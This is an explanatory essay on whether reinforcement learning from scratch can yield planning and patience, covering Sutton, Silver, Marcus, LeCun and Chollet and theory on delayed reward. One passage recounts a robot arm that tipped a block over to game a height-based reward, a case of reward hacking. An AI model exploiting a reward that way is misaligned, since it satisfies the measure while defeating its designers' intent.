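# Can machines that learn from scratch acquire planning and patience, and what does the answer say about the distance to general AI?

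## What learning from scratch, planning and patience mean

General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can learn and do nearly the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. Researchers have long disagreed about how far off it is. Part of the disagreement is about whether a machine that starts with little built-in knowledge can learn planning, which means looking ahead before acting, and patience, which means working for a reward that comes late. If general learning methods and more computing power produce these abilities, general AI may be near, since companies can buy computing power. If the abilities need mechanisms that nobody has designed, the date depends on a discovery, which is much harder to forecast.

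Prominent researchers still disagree about how close AGI is. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind and now expects it within two to three years, as Kanchwala reported in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. In April he named computing power as the biggest bottleneck at the time, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner and a founder of reinforcement learning, is more cautious. He presented his own design for an agent that plans in a July lecture, which 胡含嫣 (2026) covered in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化*. He conceded that nobody can build it yet and said AGI might take another 5, 10 or even 20 years.

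Sutton wants agents to learn like infants, from their own actions, observations and rewards, and he thinks that researchers who write human knowledge into their systems hold the field back. But he considers the learning method unfinished, so a person can believe firmly in learning from scratch and still expect general AI to be far off. Others are betting on a shorter wait. David Silver, a former DeepMind researcher, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 for a company that aims to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’*).

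### Reinforcement learning in a corridor

In reinforcement learning, a machine learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. One small example can introduce most of the vocabulary. A robot stands in a corridor divided into squares. A prize worth 1 point is one square to its left, and a prize worth 5 points is 21 squares to its right. Reaching either prize ends the attempt, and the robot starts again from its original square.

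The robot is the agent. The square it stands on is the state, a step left or right is an action, and the points are the reward. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that the robot uses to choose a step on each square. Many systems also learn a value function, an estimate of how much reward will follow from a situation. The square beside the large prize gives no reward, but it has a high value because 5 points are one step away. *Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, 2026) gives the standard formal version, the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each transition, and a number that sets how much delay matters.

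The designer chooses the reward and leaves the behaviour to the learner, which makes the method appealing but also causes much trouble. The robot's network starts with random numbers, so the robot wanders the corridor at random and, on average, reaches the small prize first in 21 attempts out of 22. If it quickly repeats whatever has earned a reward, it will settle on stepping left and may never find the 5 points. To find them it has to explore, which means sometimes trying steps that do not look best at the moment. Irpan (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, described a simulated two-legged runner with the same problem. It learned to travel on its back, probably, he guessed, because it had stumbled on flipping forward before it discovered running.

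So far the robot cannot predict what a step will do. A world model is an internal model that would let it predict what happens after an action. For example, it could predict that a step right from square 8 leads to square 9 and gives no reward. A model-based agent uses such predictions to try out moves before making them. A model-free agent has no separate world model or built-in planning procedure, and relies on the policy and value function it has learned from past rewards.

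Chess programs had a perfect world model decades ago, because the rules of chess determine exactly what position follows each move. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) traces the programs' design to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. A search function looks ahead through possible moves, and an evaluation function scores each resulting position. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, worked this way. A perfect model can be a very large advantage. Irpan pointed to a comparison on Atari video games in which an off-the-shelf tree search, which could test moves on the game emulator itself, easily outscored a model-free network. He added that the comparison was unfair, since the network did no search.

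Outside games, nobody can give the agent a perfect emulator, and researchers disagree about what a learned one should contain. Sutton objects to treating a world model as a low-level physics simulator. He thinks it should hold enough high-level knowledge to answer questions such as whether taking a certain job would make someone happy.

### Four meanings of "from scratch"

Irpan observed that learning methods lie along a continuum according to how much they assume about their surroundings. The phrase "from scratch" can refer to several points on it. It may mean only that the network starts from random weights, the numbers that training changes. It may mean that the learner never sees human examples, such as recorded games or written text. It may mean that nobody gives the learner the rules, so it must find out what its actions do. Or it may mean that the programmers supply no search procedure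 for comparing lines of play.

A system can start from scratch in one of these ways and have plenty of help in another. The table compares four systems. AlphaZero and MuZero are DeepMind systems that play games. DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM) is a model-free network that Guez, Mirza and colleagues tested mainly on puzzles in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019).

| System | Random weights at the start | Human examples | Rules of the task | Search procedure |
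|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRC | Yes | None | Not given | Not built in |
| MuZero | Yes | None | Learned, as a world model | Built in |
| AlphaZero | Yes | None | Given | Built in |
| Language model | Yes | Vast amounts of text | Often described in the text | Not built in, but the text records how people search |

Even DRC has some human knowledge built in. Its convolutional layers process an image patch by patch, which suits puzzles where neighbouring squares affect one another, and its designers added a signal that marks the edge of the board. Rewards can also carry human knowledge. While a sparse reward is given only when the agent reaches the goal, a shaped reward is also given for getting closer, so whoever writes it must already know something about the route. That knowledge is easy to get wrong. Irpan described a robot arm that was supposed to lift a red block and stack it on a blue one.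 The arm learned to tip the red block over instead, because the reward for lifting depended on the height of the block's bottom face.

"Learning from scratch" needs the most care when applied to language models, because most claims about AI in 2026 concern systems built on them. A language model's network starts with random weights and learns to predict text, most of it written by people: recipes, chess commentary, project plans, bug reports, stories about characters who wait years for something. This text records human behaviour, including a great deal of planning, so the model learns from scratch only in the sense that its weights start out random. Developers often train the model further by reinforcement learning, but that stage begins with a network the text has already shaped. Ding presents this as a benefit, because an agent with such prior knowledge can explore more sensibly and needs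 less experience than one that learns entirely from scratch.

A language model that plans well is thus weak evidence about what trial and error can produce on its own. This may not affect when general AI arrives, since a system that learned to plan from human text can still do tasks that require planning. It does matter if the human record runs short or omits something essential, and Sutton thinks it omits a lot. In the 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast episode *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he estimated that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence.

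### Two definitions of planning

Planning means choosing an action by working out what later actions and outcomes it leads to. Suppose the corridor robot has found the large prize and now walks right every time. Its behaviour shows foresight, since it passes up a quick point for five later ones, but it may not be planning. Its policy may be just a list of squares, learned in training, with "go right" written beside each, which it follows without considering what comes next. Suppose someone then walled off the right-hand side and told the robot so. An agent that plans with a world model could add the wall to the model and turn left at once, while an agent with only the list would keep walking into the wall until enough failures had changed the list.

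Real tests need harder problems than a corridor, and researchers often use Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one move made without planning ahead can make the level unsolvable.

Guez and colleagues defined planning by behaviour. They expected a planning agent to cope with new layouts, learn from fairly little data, and improve when it has more time to think. They tested the last of these by letting the network run for extra steps before its first move in Sokoban, and it then solved considerably more levels. Extra time lets a search get further, but it doesn't change the answer a fixed list returns. It helps most where a wrong move can't be undone. They also argued for ignoring the network's inner workings. A network trained to imitate a planning program almost perfectly would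 choose nearly the same moves, but it wouldn't count as planning under a definition that requires explicit look-ahead.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) defined planning by mechanism because, they argued, a network could pass behavioural tests using a complicated set of learned rules of thumb that happen to work in the puzzles at hand. Under their definition, an agent plans if it forms plans, meaning sequences of possible future actions, if it evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and if the plans then influence what it does. Older definitions of this type also required an explicit world model, which automatically ruled out every model-free agent. Bush and colleagues required only that the agent predict consequences in some way. To show that a network meets their conditions, a researcher has to find future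 moves in its internal activity, watch it revise bad plans, and then alter a plan from outside to see whether the behaviour changes with it.

A system can meet either definition without meeting the other. An agent with enough rules of thumb could pass the behavioural tests without looking ahead, while an agent with a false world model could plan carefully and still lose every level. Behaviour is the better guide for forecasting what a system can do on tasks like those in the test. Mechanism matters more for other kinds of task, because rules of thumb fitted to one type of puzzle may fail on the next, whereas a procedure for working out consequences has some chance of carrying over.

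### What patience involves

An agent can lack patience because it gives late rewards too little weight, because it cannot tell which of its actions earned them, or because it wanders off before they arrive. Each failure needs a different remedy.

The weight of a late reward depends on the discount factor, written γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's weight once for every step of delay. If R₁, R₂, R₃ and so on are the rewards on successive steps, the agent tries to maximise the expected value of

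R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

In the corridor, the small prize arrives on the first step, so it counts at its full value of 1. The large prize arrives 20 steps later, so its present value is 5 × γ²⁰. That is about 0.61 when γ = 0.9, which makes going left the best policy, and about 4.09 when γ = 0.99, which makes going right the best policy. The best policy changes at a γ of roughly 0.923.

A half-life makes these numbers easier to grasp. It is the delay n after which a reward has lost half its weight, so that γⁿ = 0.5. Taking logarithms of both sides gives n ln γ = ln 0.5, and therefore

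n = ln 0.5 / ln γ

The half-life of a reward's weight is about 69 steps for γ = 0.99 and about 693 for γ = 0.999. Each additional 9 in γ multiplies the half-life by roughly ten. A reward 1,000 steps away keeps about 37% of its weight at γ = 0.999, but only about 0.004% at γ = 0.99.

These figures are in steps, so the time they cover depends on how long a step lasts. OpenAI reported that while training OpenAI Five, its 2018 system for the team video game Dota 2, it raised γ from 0.998, a half-life of 46 seconds of play, to 0.9997, a half-life of five minutes. The formula puts those half-lives at about 346 and 2,310 steps, which fits a system that acts between seven and eight times a second. If each step were a day's work, the first half-life would be most of a year. This is one reason Sutton's design relies on "options", learned skills that each cover many small actions, so that an agent can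 plan in large jumps.

In all these cases, people set the discount factor. An agent with γ = 0.9997 gives weight to rewards over the next five minutes because its designers chose that value, not because it learned to. For tasks that are sure to end, designers can set γ to 1, which removes discounting. Weighting late rewards is therefore the easy part of patience, and whether a machine can learn patience depends mostly on the other parts.

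Credit assignment is the problem of finding which earlier actions caused a later reward. A simple learning rule adjusts the value of each square towards the reward on the next step plus the discounted value of the next square. When the robot first reaches the large prize, this rule raises only the value of the last square. The next straight run raises the value of the square before that, and the prize's influence takes 21 straight runs to reach the starting point. Better methods spread credit faster, but every method needs some success to learn from, and when rewards are sparse there may be none. If a task needs 21 correct choices between two actions, and any mistake ends the attempt, random behaviour succeeds about once in two million tries. The Atari game Montezuma's Revenge is notorious for this kind of difficulty.

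Keeping to a goal concerns how an agent behaves after it has learned. An agent may fully value a distant reward and know how to reach it, yet still drift off course. The corridor robot is fairly safe from this because it can choose each step from its current square alone. Most real work requires more information than the present situation provides. A programmer halfway through a repair cannot tell from the open file alone what the repair was for or what has already failed. Ding distinguishes policies that depend only on the present state from policies that may use everything the agent has seen and done. A long task in which the agent sees only part of the situation usually requires a policy that uses this history. The agent must then keep its goal in some form of memory, and it can lose the goal from that memory.

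## The argument over how much must be built in

Designers can build memory, a search procedure and a way of assigning credit into an agent, or they can leave the agent to learn them. Prior structure is anything that shapes an agent's learning before its own experience does: the network's architecture, given rules, built-in search, innate concepts or human data. Researchers have argued for decades about how much prior structure a generally intelligent machine needs.

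### The case for building in little

In *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay that is the best-known case against prior structure, Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that can use ever more computation win in the end, by a large margin. He based this on four observations. Researchers often try to build their own knowledge into their systems. This always helps in the short term, and it pleases the researcher. In the long run, progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge can even hold it back. The breakthrough then comes from an opposing approach that scales up search and learning.

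Chess is his first example. Most computer-chess researchers had tried to capture human understanding of the game, and Deep Blue's 1997 victory through massive search dismayed them. The same happened in Go 20 years later, once programmers combined search with a value function that the program learned by playing against itself. In speech recognition, systems that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract lost to statistical ones in the 1970s. In computer vision, researchers replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes with deep networks.

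Sutton attributed the pattern to the falling price of computation. The available computing power hardly changes during a single research project, so building in human knowledge is the quickest way to improve a system. Over a slightly longer period, far more computing power becomes available, and only methods that can use it keep improving.

*Reward is Enough* (2021), by Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton, proposes that intelligence and its associated abilities all serve one end, which is to maximise the reward an agent gets from acting in its environment. This gives a reason to expect one general method to produce many abilities. For example, to do well in a real kitchen, a robot rewarded only for cleanliness would have to recognise dirt, handle utensils, remember where things belong, and understand enough conversation to predict the next mess. AI researchers usually study such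 abilities separately and give each its own goal, such as recognising objects or predicting the next word. Slides from McGill University, where Precup teaches, present the paper as a thought experiment about whether the pursuit of reward could be the one problem behind them all. If the proposal is right, planning and patience would not have to be built in separately. A robot that stops cleaning to mend a leaking pipe collects less reward now but more later, so a good enough learner would discover that mending pipes increases its total reward.

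Building on these ideas, *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) predicts that further progress will need data that improves as the learner does, such as an agent's own experience. It argues that imitating people produces competence at many tasks but probably not superhuman ability, and that developers have used up, or soon will use up, most of the human data that could still improve a strong model. Human data also cannot contain theorems and technologies that nobody has found yet. The paper's example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that proves theorems, which started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more by reinforcement learning.

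They wanted rewards to come from measured consequences, such as a user's heart rate or exam results. If an expert instead scores the agent's advice before anyone has tried it, the agent cannot learn strategies that the expert undervalues. They also wanted agents to learn continuously over months or years, so that an agent could pursue a distant goal through steps that at first bring no benefit or even do some harm.

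Silver and Sutton conceded in the same paper that reinforcement learning agents, despite mastering Go, poker, StarCraft II and many other games, had not moved from closed problems with one exact reward to open-ended problems in the real world. Language models achieved that breadth first, by learning from human data. Silver and Sutton expected the next generation to combine the breadth of language models with the ability of game-playing agents to discover things for themselves.

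### The case for building in more

Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, put the disagreement into a formula:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here a stands for innate algorithms, r for innate ways of representing things, k for innate knowledge and e for experience. A blank slate would have no r or k and almost no a, perhaps only a rule for adjusting weights after a reward. Marcus, a psychologist, thought studies of infants and newborn animals showed that no living creature fits this description well, and he wanted AI researchers to take a, r and k seriously.

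Marcus's test case was DeepMind's Go programs, which the company described as starting from a blank slate. He replied that the programmers had supplied the rules, a tree search and convolutional layers suited to the board. DeepMind's earlier Atari system had no built-in rules or tree search. Marcus assumed that it could not have played Go at the highest level, and inferred that the Go programs' extra structure explained part of their success. He had no experiment to support the assumption, only a suspicion that DeepMind had tried the Atari system on Go, failed and not reported it. MuZero later partly supported each side, because it learned the rules from experience but kept the built-in search.

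Marcus also proposed ten candidates for innate machinery, including representations of objects, operations over variables, causality, the distinction between a kind of thing and a particular instance of it, and a capacity to weigh costs against benefits. When the moderator of a 2017 debate asked Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, about the list, LeCun answered that AI systems needed none of the ten to be innate.

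In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), LeCun nevertheless proposed a heavily designed agent, with separate modules for perception, memory, prediction, evaluation and action. When the agent plans, its perception module estimates the present situation and its actor module proposes a sequence of actions. The world model predicts the result, and a cost module scores it. The actor adjusts the sequence until the predicted cost is low, and the agent then carries out the first step. People fix part of the cost module in advance, as evolution fixed hunger and pain. The agent learns the rest, including a critic that estimates future costs, much like a value function. LeCun wanted the world model to learn mostly by observation, because trial and error needs too many trials. His design therefore has a great deal of *a* in Marcus's formula and very little *k*.

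François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, approached the matter through measurement. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill at a task reveals little about intelligence, because a developer can buy almost any level of skill with enough built-in knowledge or enough training data. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it started with and what it has experienced. In simplified form, the score on a task is

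generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Generalisation difficulty measures how far the task goes beyond what the system has already encountered, and the full formula averages over many tasks. Suppose the difficulty is 12. A learner with priors of 2 scores 1 if it needs 10 units of experience and 3 if it needs only 2. A learner that also needs only 2 units but has priors of 10 scores 1, because built-in knowledge lowers the score just as experience does.

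Chollet is therefore only partly on Marcus's side. He held that a fair comparison with people requires giving a machine roughly the knowledge people are born with, such as basic ideas about objects, goals, numbers and shapes. He designed the ARC puzzles around those ideas. Building in such knowledge can save a lot of computation. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger (2026) reported that a small program with these ideas built in and no neural network solved 13.33% of the public evaluation tasks in the second ARC set, using about 30 seconds of processor time on each.

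By Chollet's measure, learning from scratch has no merit in itself, and an agent that masters a game after millions of matches has learned very inefficiently. Whether this matters for the arrival of general AI depends on how quickly an agent can gain experience. Simulated matches run fast, so a developer may not mind needing millions of them. But Silver and Sutton acknowledged that an agent can't learn from the physical world faster than events there unfold, and that a drug trial cannot finish overnight. If each trial takes months, an inefficient learner may never get enough of them.

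### What the no-free-lunch theorem proves

Marcus used the no-free-lunch theorem, a mathematical result, to argue that some innate structure is unavoidable. To see how the theorem works, suppose the corridor robot faces three closed doors, each with either a prize or nothing behind it. It opens the first two and must guess what is behind the third. There are 2³ = 8 possible arrangements. The table shows how often two simple rules give the right answer.

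| Rule for guessing door 3 | All 8 arrangements equally likely | All doors always alike | Doors always alternate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as door 2 | 4 of 8 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Opposite of door 2 | 4 of 8 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

When all the arrangements are equally likely, no rule can predict the third door correctly more than half the time. Whatever the robot finds behind the first two doors, exactly two arrangements fit, and they differ on the third. More experience doesn't help, because even after the robot has found prizes behind 19 of 20 doors, two arrangements remain, one with a prize behind the last door and one without. The theorem generalises this to all learners, which do equally well on cases they have not seen when their results are averaged over all possible worlds with equal weight. A learner can beat chance only if it favours some patterns over others and the world contains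 those patterns.

The theorem rules out a blank slate, but it leaves open how much bias a learner needs and how specific the bias must be. "Expect more of the same" is a bias, and it applies to doors, weather and chess positions. Pedro Domingos, a machine-learning researcher whom Marcus quoted, noted that neural networks assume continuity, meaning roughly that similar inputs should give similar outputs. An assumption that broad may be enough in a world as orderly as ours. The theorem, by contrast, gives equal weight to every possible world, and nearly all of those are patternless noise in which nothing could learn. Sutton can accept the theorem without changing his position, because a preference for search and learning is also a bias. To support Marcus's list, someone would have to show that a learner with only broad biases could not learn about objects or causes from a realistic amount of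 experience, which the theorem does not address.

### Whether "reward is enough" can be tested

Herbert Roitblat argued in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) that the reward hypothesis was so vague that it was almost meaningless, and that its proponents repeatedly asserted that reward was enough without offering specific evidence. Sutton, interviewed in AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, and said that anything with a general ability to maximise reward is intelligent "almost by definition". This supports much of Roitblat's complaint, because no experiment can count against a statement that is true by definition.

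His interviewer, the psychologist Stephen Hanson, asked why the paper did not explain how an agent builds internal models. Sutton answered, "Reward is enough for the problem, in my eyes, not for the solution". On this reading, the hypothesis is about how to state the goal of an intelligent system. It doesn't imply that any existing algorithm can reach that goal, so it gives no estimate of how far off general AI is.

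More exact versions of the hypothesis can fail, and one of them has. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, a 2021 paper by David Abel and colleagues, including Precup and Singh, examines whether a reward that depends only on the present state and action can express every task. Slides from McGill University (2022) set the paper beside the hypothesis. Suppose a designer wants the corridor robot to choose either direction and never turn back. If always going left and always going right are both to earn the maximum reward, left and right must be equally good on every square. But then going right on one square and left on the next, back and forth for ever, is equally good too. No reward of this kind can permit the first two policies and discourage the third. The designer can fix this by adding the robot's previous direction to the state, so the result limits how simple a reward can be but does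 not refute the use of rewards in general.

In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022), Peter Vamplew and colleagues objected to reducing everything an agent should care about to a single number. They argued for separate scores for separate objectives, partly because an agent that maximises one number may ignore whatever its designers left out. Silver and Sutton later proposed a partial answer, in which a neural network combines many measured signals into one reward according to what the user wants, and the network changes when the user is dissatisfied. A person would then keep correcting the reward as the agent learned, which is more human guidance than one would expect from the slogan "reward is enough".

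The version of the claim that matters for forecasting is that a simple reward in a rich environment will produce general abilities with known learning methods and a feasible amount of experience. As it stands, nobody can refute this version either, because a defender can always blame a failure on an environment that was too simple or a training run that was too short. It becomes testable once someone specifies the environment, the amount of experience and the abilities in advance. Both sides can also cite evolution as a precedent, since it produced intelligence without a designer but took billions of years and left animals with a great deal built in.

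### What the bitter lesson rules out

Sutton accepted some design, though his essay is easy to read as an argument against all of it. He asked researchers to build in "only the meta-methods" that can find and capture the complexity of the world, and search and learning are themselves designed procedures. He warned against building in simple ideas about space, objects, other agents and symmetries, yet he praised modern vision networks for using only convolution and certain invariances. Convolution is itself a built-in symmetry, since it makes a network treat a pattern the same way wherever it appears in an image. Marcus includes the same property in his list of ten.

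Sutton's current design, called OaK, makes the distinction clearer. According to the abstract of his 2025 NeurIPS talk, *The Oak Architecture*, an agent needs world models and planning, and OaK provides for them in five steps. The agent constructs a feature of its experience, such as whether a door is open. It sets itself the subtask of bringing that feature about, learns an option, or extended skill, for doing so, learns a model of what the option leads to, and plans with the model. People design these steps, and the agent supplies all the features, subtasks, options and models. So Sutton and LeCun both want a designed machine with a learned world model and a planner. They differ mainly over whether it should learn chiefly from reward or from observation. Marcus wants people to supply some of the concepts as well as the design.

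Even in this narrower form, the lesson generalizes from only a few fields. In games, a program can generate any number of matches, and the rules determine who won. Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, argued that the analogy with games fails for language, because human knowledge is a large part of what a language model has to capture. A model can generate more example summaries, but it cannot supply the facts that belong in them. Speech and vision also fit the games pattern imperfectly, since the networks that won there learned largely from examples that people had labelled.

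Language models only partly fit Sutton's bitter lesson. They are general networks that improve with more computation, but they absorb human knowledge. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who has interviewed Sutton, set out the strongest argument he could find for Sutton's view that language models go against the lesson. Most of the computation spent on a language model goes into running it for users, when it learns nothing. Its training uses the equivalent of tens of thousands of years of human experience. Even the later reinforcement learning relies on environments that people built to teach particular skills. These points show that language models use computation inefficiently, but they could still lead to general AI first if their developers can pay for the extra computation.

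The lesson also gives no timeline. Even if search and learning will eventually win, the next success could be two years away or thirty. In Sutton's own examples, success in Go came some 20 years after success in chess, although the approach was the same.

Researchers can rule out the extremes by argument alone: a learner with no bias, and a reward that depends only on the present situation yet suits every task. To measure how much a particular piece of built-in structure helps, they have to train systems that differ in that piece, give them more and more data, and see whether the gap between them closes. Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues did this for convolution in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), comparing convolutional networks with transformers, which have much less built-in knowledge of how images work. The convolutional networks were better after training on about 1.3 million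 images, but the transformers overtook them after about 300 million. This is a small example of the bitter lesson, though it took over 200 times as much data. Nobody has yet run an equally clean comparison for objects, causes or planning across the range of tasks that people do.

### The rival programmes in 2026

Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, has the most extreme programme. According to Cooley's *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026), it aims to build a "superlearner" that discovers all knowledge from its own experience, and was valued at $5.1 billion after the investment. Huang and Lin, partners at Sequoia Capital, one of the lead investors, write in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that the system is to learn everything from basic motor skills to intellectual breakthroughs without pre-training or imitation. This goes further than the paper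 Silver wrote with Sutton a year earlier, in which a small amount of human data could support a large amount of independent learning.

AI may design even the learning algorithm. Kahn reported in September that Junhyuk Oh, who will run reinforcement learning at Ineffable, was among the first researchers to use AI to discover new reinforcement learning algorithms. If the company does the same, it will be trying to shrink the a in Marcus's formula as well as the k. Adshead (2026) reported in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* that the company has also arranged a large supply of computing power from Google Cloud. Kahn's September account covered the company's money, staff and computing power but no research results, so the investment shows confidence in Silver but is not yet evidence that the method works.

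A common objection to learning from scratch is that people do not do it. OpenMined's *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson* points out that modern physicists inherit calculus and extend it without rederiving it. But inherited knowledge can contain errors. Silver and Sutton imagine an agent trained on the human thought of 5,000 years ago, which might have explained physical events by spirits and could have found its mistake only by testing its beliefs against the world. An agent that inherits human knowledge and then runs experiments would benefit from both, and neither argument shows that it must discard that knowledge first.

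Sutton has chosen a smaller and slower approach. In 2026 he and his former student Khurram Javed left John Carmack's company Keen Technologies to found Oak Lab in Toronto. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* quotes him calling current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and in need of fundamentally new ideas. Oak Lab aims to build a mind with a trillion parameters that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry's fix for running out of data is 'a big mistake'* reports a timescale of five to ten years.

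The founders start from what they call the big world hypothesis. On Sequoia Capital's podcast, they argued that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's knowledge is always approximate and needs constant updating. A network that stops learning when its developers release it will go out of date, and synthetic data cannot make up for what it misses. The known obstacle to continual learning is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones. Sutton called it "totally curable" with methods he and his colleagues have developed. Other parts of OaK are less advanced. According to the blogger galtay's notes on his talk, Sutton said that some steps seemed done, others needed better continual learning, and for some he had many ideas but no specific proposal.

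Sutton criticises language models partly for this inability to keep learning. He also argued in June, The Decoder reports, that generative AI imitates well but cannot make real discoveries because it cannot evaluate its own outputs. AlphaProof, which he and Silver had used as an example a year earlier, suggests that this conclusion is too strong. It started from human proofs and went on to solve new problems, with a formal proof checker evaluating its attempts. Sutton's criticism is stronger in fields without such a checker. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, has defended language models on other grounds. In The Next Web's summary of his view, they are more like ghosts distilled from human writing than animals that grow up through experience, and improving them is a legitimate path to AI.

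Marcus still argues for hybrids of neural networks and symbolic programs. In a July 2025 essay, *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, he counted language models that write and run code as such hybrids and took their progress as support for his position. A code interpreter is prior structure, since people wrote it, but it is a general tool with no built-in concept of an object or a cause. Its success therefore supports his case for symbols much more than his list of innate concepts.

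LeCun announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta to found a company, now called Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, to build systems that understand the physical world, remember and plan. He had already published work on this at Meta. In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), Mido Assran, LeCun and colleagues trained a world model on more than a million hours of internet video and then on about 62 hours of recordings from robot arms. Given a picture of the goal, the system used a built-in search over possible actions to plan movements for arms in laboratories it had never seen. For longer tasks, such as picking up an object and putting it somewhere else, the researchers also had to supply pictures of the intermediate steps.

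## What theory says about delayed reward

The V-JEPA 2 researchers turned one long task into several short ones by supplying pictures of the intermediate steps. Mathematics can show how much this kind of help matters, because a late reward causes three separate difficulties. The agent must find the reward, assign credit for it and, if it learns a value function, carry its estimates back over many steps without letting the errors pile up. A task can be very hard in one of these ways and easy in the others.

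### Finding the reward in a combination lock

Theorists use an imaginary combination lock to study the problem of finding a reward. The lock has two buttons and opens only after one particular sequence of 20 presses. Opening it earns the only reward. There are 2²⁰ possible sequences, so random play succeeds on average once in 1,048,576 tries, and each press added to the sequence halves the chance.

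How much a better explorer can improve on this depends on what the lock reveals. If the lock is silent until the last press, the agent can only avoid repeating itself, and it needs about half a million tries on average. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, proved that no algorithm escapes this in the worst case. For any algorithm, there is some task with A actions and T steps on which it needs at least

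T × (Aᵀ/2 − 1)

steps to have an even chance of finding the best policy. With two buttons and 20 presses, that is about 10.5 million presses.

A lock that shows its position is far easier to open. Suppose a display counts the correct presses so far, and a wrong press ends the attempt. Random play still succeeds only once in a million tries, but an agent can explore deliberately by recording which buttons it has tried at each position and heading for the untried ones. It learns the right button for one position from each failure, so it fails at most 20 times before it opens the lock. R-MAX, a directed-exploration algorithm, has a general guarantee of this type. In a deterministic task with S states, it needs at most on the order of S × A × T steps, which is 800 for this lock. The guarantee is useless for the silent lock, where each history of presses is a separate state and S is about a million.

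Intermediate signals help too. If the silent lock clicked after every five correct presses, the agent could solve each group of five separately. A group has 2⁵ = 32 possible sequences, so four groups take at most 4 × 32 = 128 tries. But as with any shaped reward, someone who already knows something about the solution has to design the clicks.

### The effective horizon

Few real tasks give as little feedback as the silent lock. Suppose that after the last press it gave one point for every correct press before the first mistake. The reward would come just as late, but random attempts that began with the right button would earn almost 2 points on average, while those that began with the wrong one would earn nothing. The agent could soon learn the first press, then the second, and so on. Laidlaw and colleagues used an example like this to show that delay alone doesn't make a task hard.

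They turned the idea into a measure with the help of a deliberately simple algorithm. At each step it tries every sequence of the next k actions, finishes each one m times with random play, and averages the scores. It keeps the first action of the best sequence and moves on. The total experience this takes is T²Aᵏm steps, which is the same as

T² × Aᴴ, where H = k + log m / log A

The smallest H that works is called the effective horizon. It is about as long as the lock itself for the silent lock, but hardly grows with length for the lock that rewards each correct press. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, the effective horizon is at most 10.2. The worst-case formula gives about 10²⁵ steps for that game, but PPO and DQN, two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, both solved it in under 1.5 million steps.

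To test the measure, Laidlaw and colleagues listed every state of 155 short deterministic games and puzzles, some with tens of millions of states. In about two thirds of the games and puzzles, an agent could play perfectly by always choosing the action that would work best if all its later actions were random. PPO found the best policy in 95 of the 155, and 80 of those 95 had this property. Estimates for PPO based on the effective horizon were typically wrong by a factor of about 31, compared with 72 billion for the worst-case formula.

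A game can therefore last a long time without testing foresight much, and success at a long game is weak evidence that an agent can handle long horizons unless random play gives few hints. The effective horizon also predicted how much a pre-trained starting policy would help, since an agent that begins with sensible habits meets rewards more often than one that acts at random. But it was tested only on deterministic tasks of 10 to 200 steps. Calculating it requires a full table of the task, and it ignores a network's ability to apply what it learns in one state to similar ones.

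### Passing value back along a chain

Temporal-difference learning is the simple rule that carried the prize's value back along the robot's corridor. After the agent moves from state s to state s′ and receives reward r, it changes its estimate V(s) like this:

new V(s) = V(s) + α × (r + γV(s′) − V(s))

The expression in parentheses is the temporal-difference error, the gap between the agent's previous estimate and the one its latest experience supports. The learning rate α sets the fraction of that gap each update closes.

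In a simple example, an agent moves through five states in order, A to E, and earns a reward of 1 for leaving E. All values start at 0, γ is 1 and α is ½. On the first run, the steps from A to E change no values, because every state is still worth 0. The final step earns the reward, so V(E) rises to 0.5, halfway to 1. On the second run, the step from D to E raises V(D) to 0.25, halfway to V(E), and the final step then raises V(E) to 0.75. The table shows the values after later runs.

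| After run | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
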